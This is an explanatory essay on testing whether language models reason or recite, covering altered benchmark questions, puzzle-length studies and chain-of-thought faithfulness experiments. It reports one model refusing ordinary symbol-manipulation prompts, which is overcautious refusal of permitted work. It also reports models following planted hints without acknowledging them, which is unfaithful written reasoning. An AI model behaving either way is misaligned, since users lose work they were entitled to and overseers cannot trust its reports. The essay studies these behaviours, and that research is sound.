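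*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report (Hunt, 2026), quotes the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre as calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". Mestre objected that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published the work but had shared it with Claude while using the chatbot for research. He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested.

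*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Irish Times, reports Anthropic's answer that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. If that is true, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the agents by either route. Two groups that search public DNA databases for unusual patterns may also find the same one independently.

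A leak, a hint from a scientist and an independent discovery could all lead to the same enzymes, so the finding alone doesn't show which one happened. The useful evidence would be the record of what went into training and the instructions people gave the agents, both of which Anthropic holds. Mestre's suggestion implies that a scientist who knows where to look can also put part of the answer into the question, and no search of the training data would find that kind of leak.

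To avoid such disputes, a tester can fix the version of the model before writing the questions, record every instruction, and keep the answers away from any AI service until the test is over. Keeping the answers away from AI has become difficult. Some of the physicists who wrote problems for TheoPhysEval used AI to work out the answers, even though they knew the answers had to stay private.

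## Change familiar questions and study the errors

Writing a question that nobody has answered requires an expert, and proving that nobody has answered it can take even longer than writing it. An easier method is to change a question the model already answers correctly. A model that recites and a model that reasons both get the familiar version right, but they should differ in how often they fail on the changed version and in which wrong answers they give.

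### What each kind of system should do

Suppose a model correctly answers that 12 pencils cost $1.60 if three cost 40 cents. A tester can then change the numbers or wording, add an irrelevant fact, change a rule, or make the problem longer. A pure lookup table has no entry for the new versions. A more realistic system that relies on recall would find the most similar question in its store and return that question's answer. Other systems use rules of thumb, such as "if the question contains *each*, multiply".

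| Change (correct answer) | Recall of the closest stored question | Rules of thumb | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pencils instead of 12 ($2.00) | $1.60 | Right if the usual cue words are there | Right, apart from slips in arithmetic |
| Two of the pencils are shorter than the rest ($1.60) | Right, because the old answer still holds | Wrong if a rule uses every number | Right |
| Every fourth pencil is free ($1.20) | $1.60 | Often a mixture of old and new rules | Right, though perhaps slower |
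| Several more purchases and a discount | Wrong once no stored question is close | Wrong where the rules run out | Gradually worse, as slips add up |

The wrong answers can be more informative than the score. If a model keeps answering $1.60 when asked about 15 pencils, it is probably recalling the answer to the original question. If its answers scatter around the correct answer, $2.00, it probably has the right method but makes arithmetic mistakes. Adding an irrelevant fact to the question is a good way to detect rules of thumb but a poor way to detect recall, because the memorized answer is still correct.

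### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 grade-school word problems from the GSM8k set into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, while keeping the answers whole numbers. They gave the 5,000 new questions to 25 models. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored 87.0% on the 100 originals and 79.1% on the new versions. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%, and GPT-4o only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that the models were trying to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

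They also wrote that every model did worse on the new versions, although their table shows o1-mini rising from 93.0% to 94.5%. More seriously, they had 5,000 altered questions but only 100 originals. A model with a true accuracy of 87% will often score three or four points too high or too low on 100 questions, but their statistical test treated the original score as exact. In a later version of the paper, they accept that their results would not be statistically significant under a test that allows for this uncertainty, though they defend their assumptions.

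In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, using a method that treats the 50 versions of a problem as related. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also had harder arithmetic because they contained larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had widened the ranges to get enough whole-number answers. Allowing for the size of the numbers made the change insignificant in four of the eight.

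The causes also seemed to differ between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the calculations, so its main difficulty was probably arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the worked examples listed each quantity under a heading, which suggests that it had been losing track of what each number referred to. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reuse of learned patterns. All the models in this repeat were old and small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

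### Whether a drop is more than chance

A simple test pairs each original question with one altered version. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 500 such pairs. It gets both versions right in 340 pairs, both wrong in 70, only the original right in 60, and only the altered version right in 30. Its score therefore falls 6 percentage points, from 80% (400 correct) on the originals to 74% (370 correct) on the altered versions.

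1. Set aside the 410 pairs with the same result in both forms, because they don't favour either form.
2. If the alteration made no difference, each of the other 90 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and we would expect about 45 of each.
3. McNemar's statistic squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their total: (60 − 30)² ÷ 90 = 10.
4. When the alteration makes no difference, chance produces a value of 10 or more only about 16 times in 10,000. Researchers usually take anything above 3.84, which chance exceeds 5% of the time, as significant.

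The same 6-point drop would be weaker evidence if the model's answers were less stable. If 100 pairs went from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right, the statistic would be 900 ÷ 170, or about 5.3. The calculation also assumes 500 separate problems. Fifty versions each of ten problems would give the same number of pairs but much less information, since a model that misreads one story may get all 50 versions of it wrong.

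This test can establish that the alteration made the questions harder for the model. It can't establish why.

### What newer models do

New numbers now have only a small effect on stronger models' scores. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave the GSM-Symbolic questions to models from 2025. GPT-5 scored 1.3 points lower than on GSM8k, o3 2.2 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.9 points lower. Paraphrasing the original GSM8k questions lowered GPT-5's score by less than a tenth of a point.

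Singh and colleagues also changed the story while keeping the numbers and the answer, so that a problem about spreading bacteria became one about a rumour or a fire. When they combined new stories with the GSM-Symbolic numbers, GPT-5 lost 7.6 points. Some of that loss must come from how the researchers filtered the questions, rather than from the model depending on familiar stories. They tried each question on three older models and discarded many that all three got right, so the remaining set contains more hard questions than a random sample of new stories would.

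Results on harder mathematics are similar for the best models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 alterations to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, including some that scramble the text. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two smaller open models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, largely because it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its score alone could be mistaken for evidence that it failed to reason.

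The leading models of 2024 struggled with much simpler questions. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) asked how many sisters Alice's brother has, given how many brothers and sisters Alice has. If she has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is a sister too. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus often failed, and their success varied widely with the numbers in the question. Similar control problems showed that the models could read the sentences and handle the numbers. A general procedure for counting siblings should work equally well whether Alice has six sisters or two. A rule that repeats the number of sisters would give six, a mistake that hurried people also make.

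### Facts that don't matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops when they added facts irrelevant to the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Across all such questions, o1-preview scored 77.4%, GPT-4o 63.1% and the small Phi-3-mini 18.0%. A system that recalled the original problem would have ignored the small kiwis. Subtracting them suggests a rule of thumb that applies an operation to every number, perhaps because word problems in the training data seldom contain a number that the solver doesn't need. Some of the added details were less clearly irrelevant than the size of the kiwis. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins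 "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a reader could fairly take that as a condition.

The results for newer models conflict. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when researchers added two irrelevant facts to school problems in Bangla, but the test used only 60 problems. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on English problems based on the same 100 that Mirzadeh's team used, and the model handled irrelevant sentences well. The difference could come from the language, the difficulty of the problems or how tempting the extra facts were.

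Golsefid built 4,473 tests from those 100 problems and gave them to four models, of which OpenAI's o4-mini was the strongest. She increased each kind of disturbance in steps and recorded the step at which a model's accuracy first fell below 80% of its normal level. Every model fell below that threshold when she added conflicting instructions, such as a command to use the wrong operation. That is hard to count as a failure of reasoning, because a model that can do the sum may have followed the command instead.

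All four models also did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem. They were much better at noticing that a question lacked essential information. Children also calculate answers to questions that can't be answered. In a French study from around 1980, teachers told 97 pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six combined the numbers to give an age.

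### New rules

Changing a question's rule separates recall from reasoning more sharply, because it makes the familiar answer wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, designed 11 tasks with changed rules. One was two-digit addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and you carry whenever a column reaches nine. To add 47 and 36, you start with 7 + 6 = 13, which is one nine and four left over. You write 4, carry 1 and get 84. A model that gives the ordinary answer, 83, has probably not applied the new rule, and one that answers 74 has probably failed to carry.

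Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 work through sums step by step, and it scored 98.2% in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. To check that it had understood the instructions, they asked it which number comes next in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time. It scored higher in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which programmers use often, than in base 9, even though base 9 is closer to base 10. We would not expect that order if accuracy depended only on how difficult the rule is.

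But a model that only recited would have done far worse. GPT-4 scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, and after seeing 16 worked examples it reached 88.4% on base-9 addition. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can both reason and recite. The results fit a model that has a partial general method for adding and is much better practiced in base 10.

The same pattern appeared in programming. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting what a program would do fell from 73.5% in Python to 24.8% in an invented language that is identical except that it counts list positions from one instead of zero. Its accuracy fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, on logic problems with premises rewritten to contradict common sense.

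These scores are from a 2023 model. Current models adapt to strange rules far better, if GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games is a fair guide.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, varied how familiar the answer was. The researchers asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A person who follows the rule letter by letter will decode a strange sentence as easily as an ordinary one. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was unlikely. It seems to have combined the rule with guesses about what people usually write.

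*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeats the tests with o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The new model did much better and familiarity affected it less, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more intermediate text when the answer was unlikely.

All these studies rely on guesses about what was in the model's training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. They taught the models to transform short strings of letters with two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so LAMP becomes YNZC. The other rotates the letters' positions, so LAMP becomes AMPL. The models made no errors on the combinations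 of operations used in training, but got almost none right on combinations withheld from training. They also failed on strings longer or shorter than those in training. A little extra training on the new cases restored their accuracy.

The researchers controlled the training data, so they could be sure that the model hadn't seen the new combinations before. But training on only one kind of exercise does little to make a model learn a general method. Models trained on a large share of the internet have thousands of ways of combining operations in their training data. The study shows that fluent step-by-step answers can come from a method that works only on a very narrow range of problems, but we can't infer from it how narrow that range is for a large commercial model.

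### Definitions and their uses

A tester can also keep the concept and change the task. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to recognise, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

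Models failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example of a concept. When they had to recognise examples, they got a little over a quarter of the questions wrong. The researchers report this as 55%, on a scale where guessing, which gets half the questions wrong, counts as 100%. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and someone who can define it can usually use it. We can't assume this about a model, because its training text contains plenty of definitions. If a model can define a concept but can't use it, that is good evidence that it recited the definition. It is weaker evidence about everything else the model does, because a task such as writing a rhyming poem also takes skills that defining rhyme doesn't.

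Predicting an orbit is similarly different from knowing what causes it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model on planetary orbits in millions of simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then briefly trained it to predict the force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's law of gravity, in which force falls with the square of the distance, a few examples should have been enough. They call this an *inductive bias* probe because it tests which pattern a model tends to infer from limited data.

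The forces the model predicted didn't follow Newton's law. The formula that best fitted them was strange, and it differed for each sample of solar systems. This is what we would expect if the model had learned many local rules, each suited to a range of orbits. Running the probe requires permission to train the model further, so an ordinary user can't do it, but nobody has to interpret the model's internal workings. The probe can also miss knowledge that a model has. For example, Vafa and colleagues gave a version of the task to general models such as o3, which did badly although they can state Newton's law.

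### Longer puzzles and the dispute over them

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, several of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, published the best-known test of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

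"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models that write out long reasoning, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles of increasing size. Each model got 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move. The models did well on small puzzles and got worse as the puzzles grew, until their accuracy collapsed to almost zero, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Close to that point the models began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

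Critics objected that the longest puzzles needed more text than a model could produce. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made their first mistake far too early for this to be the cause, after about 40 of the 255 moves with eight disks and within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves with ten. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the paper. Their response answers the objection for the puzzle sizes where accuracy began to collapse.

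The objection about River Crossing was more damaging. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so the researchers had failed models for not solving impossible problems. Their revised paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and they point out that most models failed with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another group tested only solvable versions and found that models could handle more than 100 pairs.

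That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat that holds four allows a routine that works for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the player repeats this. The three-pair puzzle with a boat for two has no such routine, so the player has to search for a safe order. Making a puzzle bigger therefore doesn't always make it harder. The same follow-up found that models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when the researchers broke the task into stages, so the output limit wasn't the only problem.

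*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with the help of Claude Opus, reports a test in which models wrote a short program to print the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing all 32,767 moves themselves. They did so with very high accuracy, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. But the test was preliminary, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could recite it. Shojaee and colleagues make much the same point when they explain why they didn't allow tools. A better test would ask for a short program that solves a puzzle with an unfamiliar rule, because that would avoid both the long list of moves and the textbook solution.

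The sudden collapse is also weaker evidence than it appears. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If it had the right method but made a mistake in about one move out of 150, its chance of getting all 255 moves right would be about 18%. The same error rate would give 43% with seven disks and only 3% with nine, so accuracy would fall sharply even with the same method. The collapse remained when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from the way DeepSeek-R1 chooses its words, which rules out one source of mistakes but not the others.

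A steady rate of slips doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing. That would be a sign of recall, but an equally good explanation is that River Crossing requires search, while in the Tower of Hanoi a simple rule determines each move.

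Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the method to many copies of a small model, asked each for a single move, and let the copies vote. The model could evidently apply the method at every stage of a very long puzzle when other copies caught its mistakes. The Apple study is therefore still good evidence that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a few hundred steps on their own, but not that they were reciting.

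### Harder or just less familiar

A drop in score may mean only that the altered question is harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 is arguably harder than base 10 because it has an extra digit, and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer. Musicians asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key often recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step. A tester can allow for this by including familiar questions with the same number of steps. If a model does as badly on those, the steps probably caused the drop.

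People also reason worse about unfamiliar things. In an experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982), students had to check a rule about four cards by turning over only the ones that could break it. When the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, 29 out of 40 correctly chose the cards for the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. When a rule of the same form concerned letters and numbers, none chose correctly. The students could evidently follow the logic when the subject was familiar, and nobody takes their failure with letters and numbers as evidence that they had recited the answer about beer.

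Wu and colleagues suspect that people would do well at their altered tasks given enough time, but they didn't test anyone. The Apple researchers didn't test people on their long puzzles either. Few people could write out 1,023 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, and we would suspect poor concentration before poor reasoning. If any drop in performance counts as proof of recitation, most people will fail the test too. To show that a model depends more on familiar material than people do, researchers need to give both the same questions, the same time and the same chance to make notes.

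### When the changes become familiar too

A model's score may not drop on altered questions because the model has practised the alterations. The GSM-Symbolic templates have been public since 2024, and a developer could generate millions of training questions from them. Solutions to the Alice problem are all over the internet. Even a tester who writes new versions may use a kind of change that models now routinely train on.

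Mirzadeh and colleagues showed how little such practice can transfer. They added one or two conditions to GSM-Symbolic problems. In a problem about the cost of a phone call, for example, one extra condition lowers the price after 25 minutes, and another gives a discount on large bills. They trained the small model Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra condition. Its score improved slightly on problems with one extra condition made from other templates but fell on problems with two, so a test with only one extra condition would have missed the decline.

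Singh and colleagues partly address this by generating new stories for each test, so that a developer can't train on the exact questions. The developer can still train on questions changed by the same method. A tester can make that harder by combining changes that rarely occur together, such as a new rule and an irrelevant fact. For example, if every fourth pencil is free and two of the 12 are shorter than the rest, the answer is $1.20. A model that recalls the original will answer $1.60, and one that leaves out the short pencils will calculate the price of eight and answer about $1.07.

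## Check whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model that answers the pencil question correctly will usually explain that 12 pencils make four groups of three, and that four times 40 cents is $1.60. Written reasoning like this isn't a reliable record of how the model got its answer, because the model generates the steps just as it generates the answer, and its training data contains many worked solutions to imitate. If the steps were reliable, nobody would need to alter questions and study the errors.

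Training does little to make a model report its own method. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 17,000 long solutions written by another model, and its score on a hard mathematics exam rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Training that rewards correct answers usually ignores the content of the written steps, as *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) points out. Neither method checks that the steps match the calculation inside the network.

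Unlike a later explanation, steps written before an answer can help produce it. The model processes its earlier text again before it produces each new token, so if it has written "four groups", it can use those words in the next step. A tester can find out whether it used them by altering the text.

### Four ways to interfere

| Test | On the pencil question | Result that favours the written steps |
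|---|---|---|
| Cut the steps short | Delete everything after "four groups of three" and ask for the answer at once | The model often gives a different answer |
| Insert an error | Change "four groups" to "five groups" and let the model continue | The model answers $2.00, which follows from the error |
| Use filler | Replace the steps with a row of dots | Accuracy falls to what the model scores without steps |
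| Plant a hint | Add that a professor thinks the answer is $1.80 | If the model switches to $1.80, its steps mention the professor |

The first three tests require a model whose reasoning the tester can edit, usually one with downloadable weights. Planting a hint requires only a service that displays the model's reasoning.

The editing tests show whether the answer depended on the steps, but not where the steps came from. If a model copies a worked solution from memory, its answer may still depend on every line. Ruling out such copying requires a question the model hasn't seen before.

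An inserted error can also mislead the tester. If the model still answers $1.60, it may have ignored the steps, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. *CRoS* (2026) reports that models explored and corrected themselves less when researchers rewarded them for changing their answers after such errors.

### What happened when researchers edited the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the editing tests on a 175-billion-parameter model that typically wrote about four sentences before answering. The steps changed its answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary science questions. On the easiest science set, the model scored 96% with or without the steps.

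In one algebra question, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The researchers had another model change 24% to 20% in the written steps. The tested model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% wasn't among the options, it chose a wrong one, which shows that its answer depended on the written steps.

Lanham and colleagues also found that bigger models relied less on their written steps. On seven of the eight sets of questions, the steps changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. A model that can answer a question immediately doesn't need the steps, so they may contribute little to its answer.

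Newer models show the same split between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at different points in their reasoning and made them answer. On general-knowledge questions, which mostly require recall, the models could often give their eventual answer almost from the start, long before a second model could predict it from the written steps. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's early answers were close to guesses, and they improved at about the same rate as the second model's predictions. GPT-OSS showed a larger gap between the two.

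Even on problems where the steps help, many of them come after the answer is settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning off after each sentence to find the one that raised the model's confidence most. Google's Gemma 4 often reached that point within the first quarter of its text, while a smaller GPT-OSS model took until around the middle. The GPT-OSS model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers before that point, and in 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it.

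That comparison favours the researchers' conclusion that the later steps have little effect, because altering the later numbers left the decisive sentence intact. Many of the later steps were also checks, and a check that finds no mistake shouldn't change the answer.

### Hints that the model doesn't mention

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits the hint test to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave models example questions whose correct answers followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models often followed these cues without mentioning them in their explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

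Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six categories of hint. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with hints that all pointed to the same wrong option. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that option. An AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

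DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that his judge was more lenient. The choice of judge can greatly affect the rate. For hints from a supposed Stanford professor, it was 53.9% according to one judge and 97.3% according to a combination of keyword matching and three other AI judges. A model may mention the professor without acknowledging that the opinion decided its answer, and the two methods treat such cases differently. Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, because any added sentence can change a model's answer when the model is uncertain. An irrelevant sentence of the same length would have been a useful control.

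A tester who reads only the final answers shown to the user will miss most references to the hint. In a rough keyword count, about 88% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with about 29% of the final answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that written reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They took cases in which small models had followed a hint without mentioning it, and replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In one setting, this changed the answer 60% of the time, so in those cases both the reasoning and the unmentioned hint had affected the answer.

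They also sampled many explanations for each question. For one small Gemma model, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90%. A model that mentions the professor in just 13% of its explanations would reach 89% over 16 independent attempts, so a user, who normally sees one explanation, could still rarely see the professor mentioned.

A remembered answer could influence a model in the same way as a planted one. The model might recall that the answer is $1.60 and then write a calculation that produces that number. The hint experiments give us no reason to expect the model to mention the memory in its written reasoning.

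### Training on the wrong steps

If steps help because they teach a model a method, then irrelevant steps should not help. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example showed a search by A*, a standard algorithm, before giving the path. A* repeatedly explores the square with the lowest total of distance already travelled and estimated distance to the goal. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every step a model wrote.

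A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. Adding the correct searches to the training data raised this to 79.9%. Another model, trained on the same mazes and paths but with each search taken from a different maze, solved 83.3%, even though none of the searches it wrote were valid for the maze it was solving. After further training that rewarded correct paths, this model solved 99.5% and the model trained on correct searches solved 89.6%.

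The irrelevant steps clearly helped, since the model trained without steps did far worse. They may have given the network more room to compute, or carried information in a form that no reader would recognise. Either way, a reader who took the written search to be the model's method would have been wrong. The result comes from small models that had learned only one kind of puzzle, so we can't infer from it how often the same thing happens in a commercial chatbot.

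Experiments with larger models gave similar results but also showed a limit. Li and colleagues' model averaged 66.3% on four mathematics tests after training on correct solutions, and 63.1% after training on a smaller set of solutions that all had wrong final answers. Replacing 70% of the digits in the correct solutions with random ones still gave 62.0%. But replacing all the digits gave 2.7%, and shuffling all the reasoning steps gave 56.1%, slightly below the model's 56.7% before any of this training.

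Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested a four-billion-parameter model on the same questions before and after training it only on incorrect solutions to them. Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%. A model that only recited its training data would have repeated the incorrect answers, so this one had evidently picked up a way of working from the solutions and could apply it more successfully than they did. *Shape of Thought* (2025) observes that a solution with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps, which makes the result less surprising.

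### Dots in place of words

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that replacing the written reasoning steps with dots gave no benefit over answering immediately. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that a small model could learn to use dots. The model solved a version of the 3SUM problem when dots came before its answer, and failed without them.

Some large models now benefit from dots without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave models short chains of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asked for a value such as 3da − 79, which is 164. Adding dots or similar filler before the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. When the task was to add two recalled facts, DeepSeek V3 gained only three points.

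If a model does as well with dots as with sentences in the filler test, its sentences may not contribute to its answers, but that doesn't show that the model is reciting. The equations have to be worked out, and the model did this without writing any steps.

### Problems that don't fit in one pass

Dots can't replace every kind of step. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) use this limit in *Ceiling of a Task* to prove that some tasks need written steps.

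1. A single pass can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence, however long the question is.
2. If a tester replaces the steps with dots, the answer can draw only on the question and the dots. The model can process both in a fixed number of passes.
3. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed the best that any computation with a fixed number of layers could achieve on the task.
4. If that limit is no better than guessing, all the accuracy above guessing must come from the content of the steps.

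In one such task, the model receives a list of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations and has to give the final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, and a natural solution is to note the orientation after each one. Small transformers trained to write these notes were right every time, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the notes with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Without notes, models with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rotations, respectively.

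The proof applies to any transformer, but only on problems that are long enough relative to its number of layers. Qwen3-32B got 62% of four-rotation problems right with its full reasoning and at most 3% with filler. A much smaller, four-layer network could learn to follow 30 rotations in one pass, so Qwen3-32B's failure with filler must come from what it had learned and not from a hard limit. The theory also relies partly on conjecture, since *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the wider classes of problem that written steps make possible as "believed to be" beyond a single pass.

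*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a model gains little from writing out its reasoning if doubling the length of the question adds only a fixed number of steps. It gains much more if the number of steps doubles too.

Nobody has worked out these limits for ordinary mathematics problems, but the steps matter a great deal there too. When He and colleagues replaced the reasoning with filler, four open models lost 52 to 60 percentage points on the benchmark MATH-500, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 on a harder exam. It scored 13% on that exam with the first quarter of its reasoning, 33% with half and 60% with three quarters.

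Those gains closely followed how often the kept part already contained an answer. Shuffling the sentences of the full reasoning also made almost no difference, presumably because the model could still find the sentence with the answer. So when the model gives its final answer, it may only be copying one it worked out earlier, while writing the steps.

The length of the written reasoning is, by itself, a poor sign of effort. In the maze experiments, a model's searches were longer for harder mazes of the type it had trained on, but on another type their length was unrelated to difficulty.

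### What a well-explained answer is worth

A reader can check an argument without knowing how anyone came up with it. If every line of a proof follows from the ones before, the conclusion is true even if the model recited the whole proof. That may be enough for someone who needs only that one answer.

Written reasoning is much weaker evidence about the model's next answer than about the one it accompanies. When a question is easy or familiar, a good explanation adds almost no evidence of reasoning beyond the correct answer itself, because the model could have recalled either or both. The evidence is stronger when the question is new, the model fails without its written steps, and an error inserted into those steps carries through to the answer. The reader can then conclude that the model used the text to work out the answer, though something the text omits may also have influenced it.

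People's explanations of their own choices can also leave out the real cause. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases give whatever reason seems plausible for the choice. A language model could do the same, since its training text contains many plausible reasons. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but the network had used a different method.

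The shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made. When someone multiplies two long numbers on paper, however, the carried digits are part of the calculation, and changing one will usually change the total. A model's written steps can also be part of the calculation on a hard problem, but on an easy one they can be explanations for an answer it had already reached, and a reader can't tell which from the wording.

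## Look for the mechanism inside the model

Written reasoning is still output, so it can't distinguish two systems that write the same thing. *Internal evidence* comes from a model's weights and its *activations*, the numbers that pass between its units while it works on a question. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls such evidence mechanistic only if researchers both examine the parts inside the model and change them to show what causes what.

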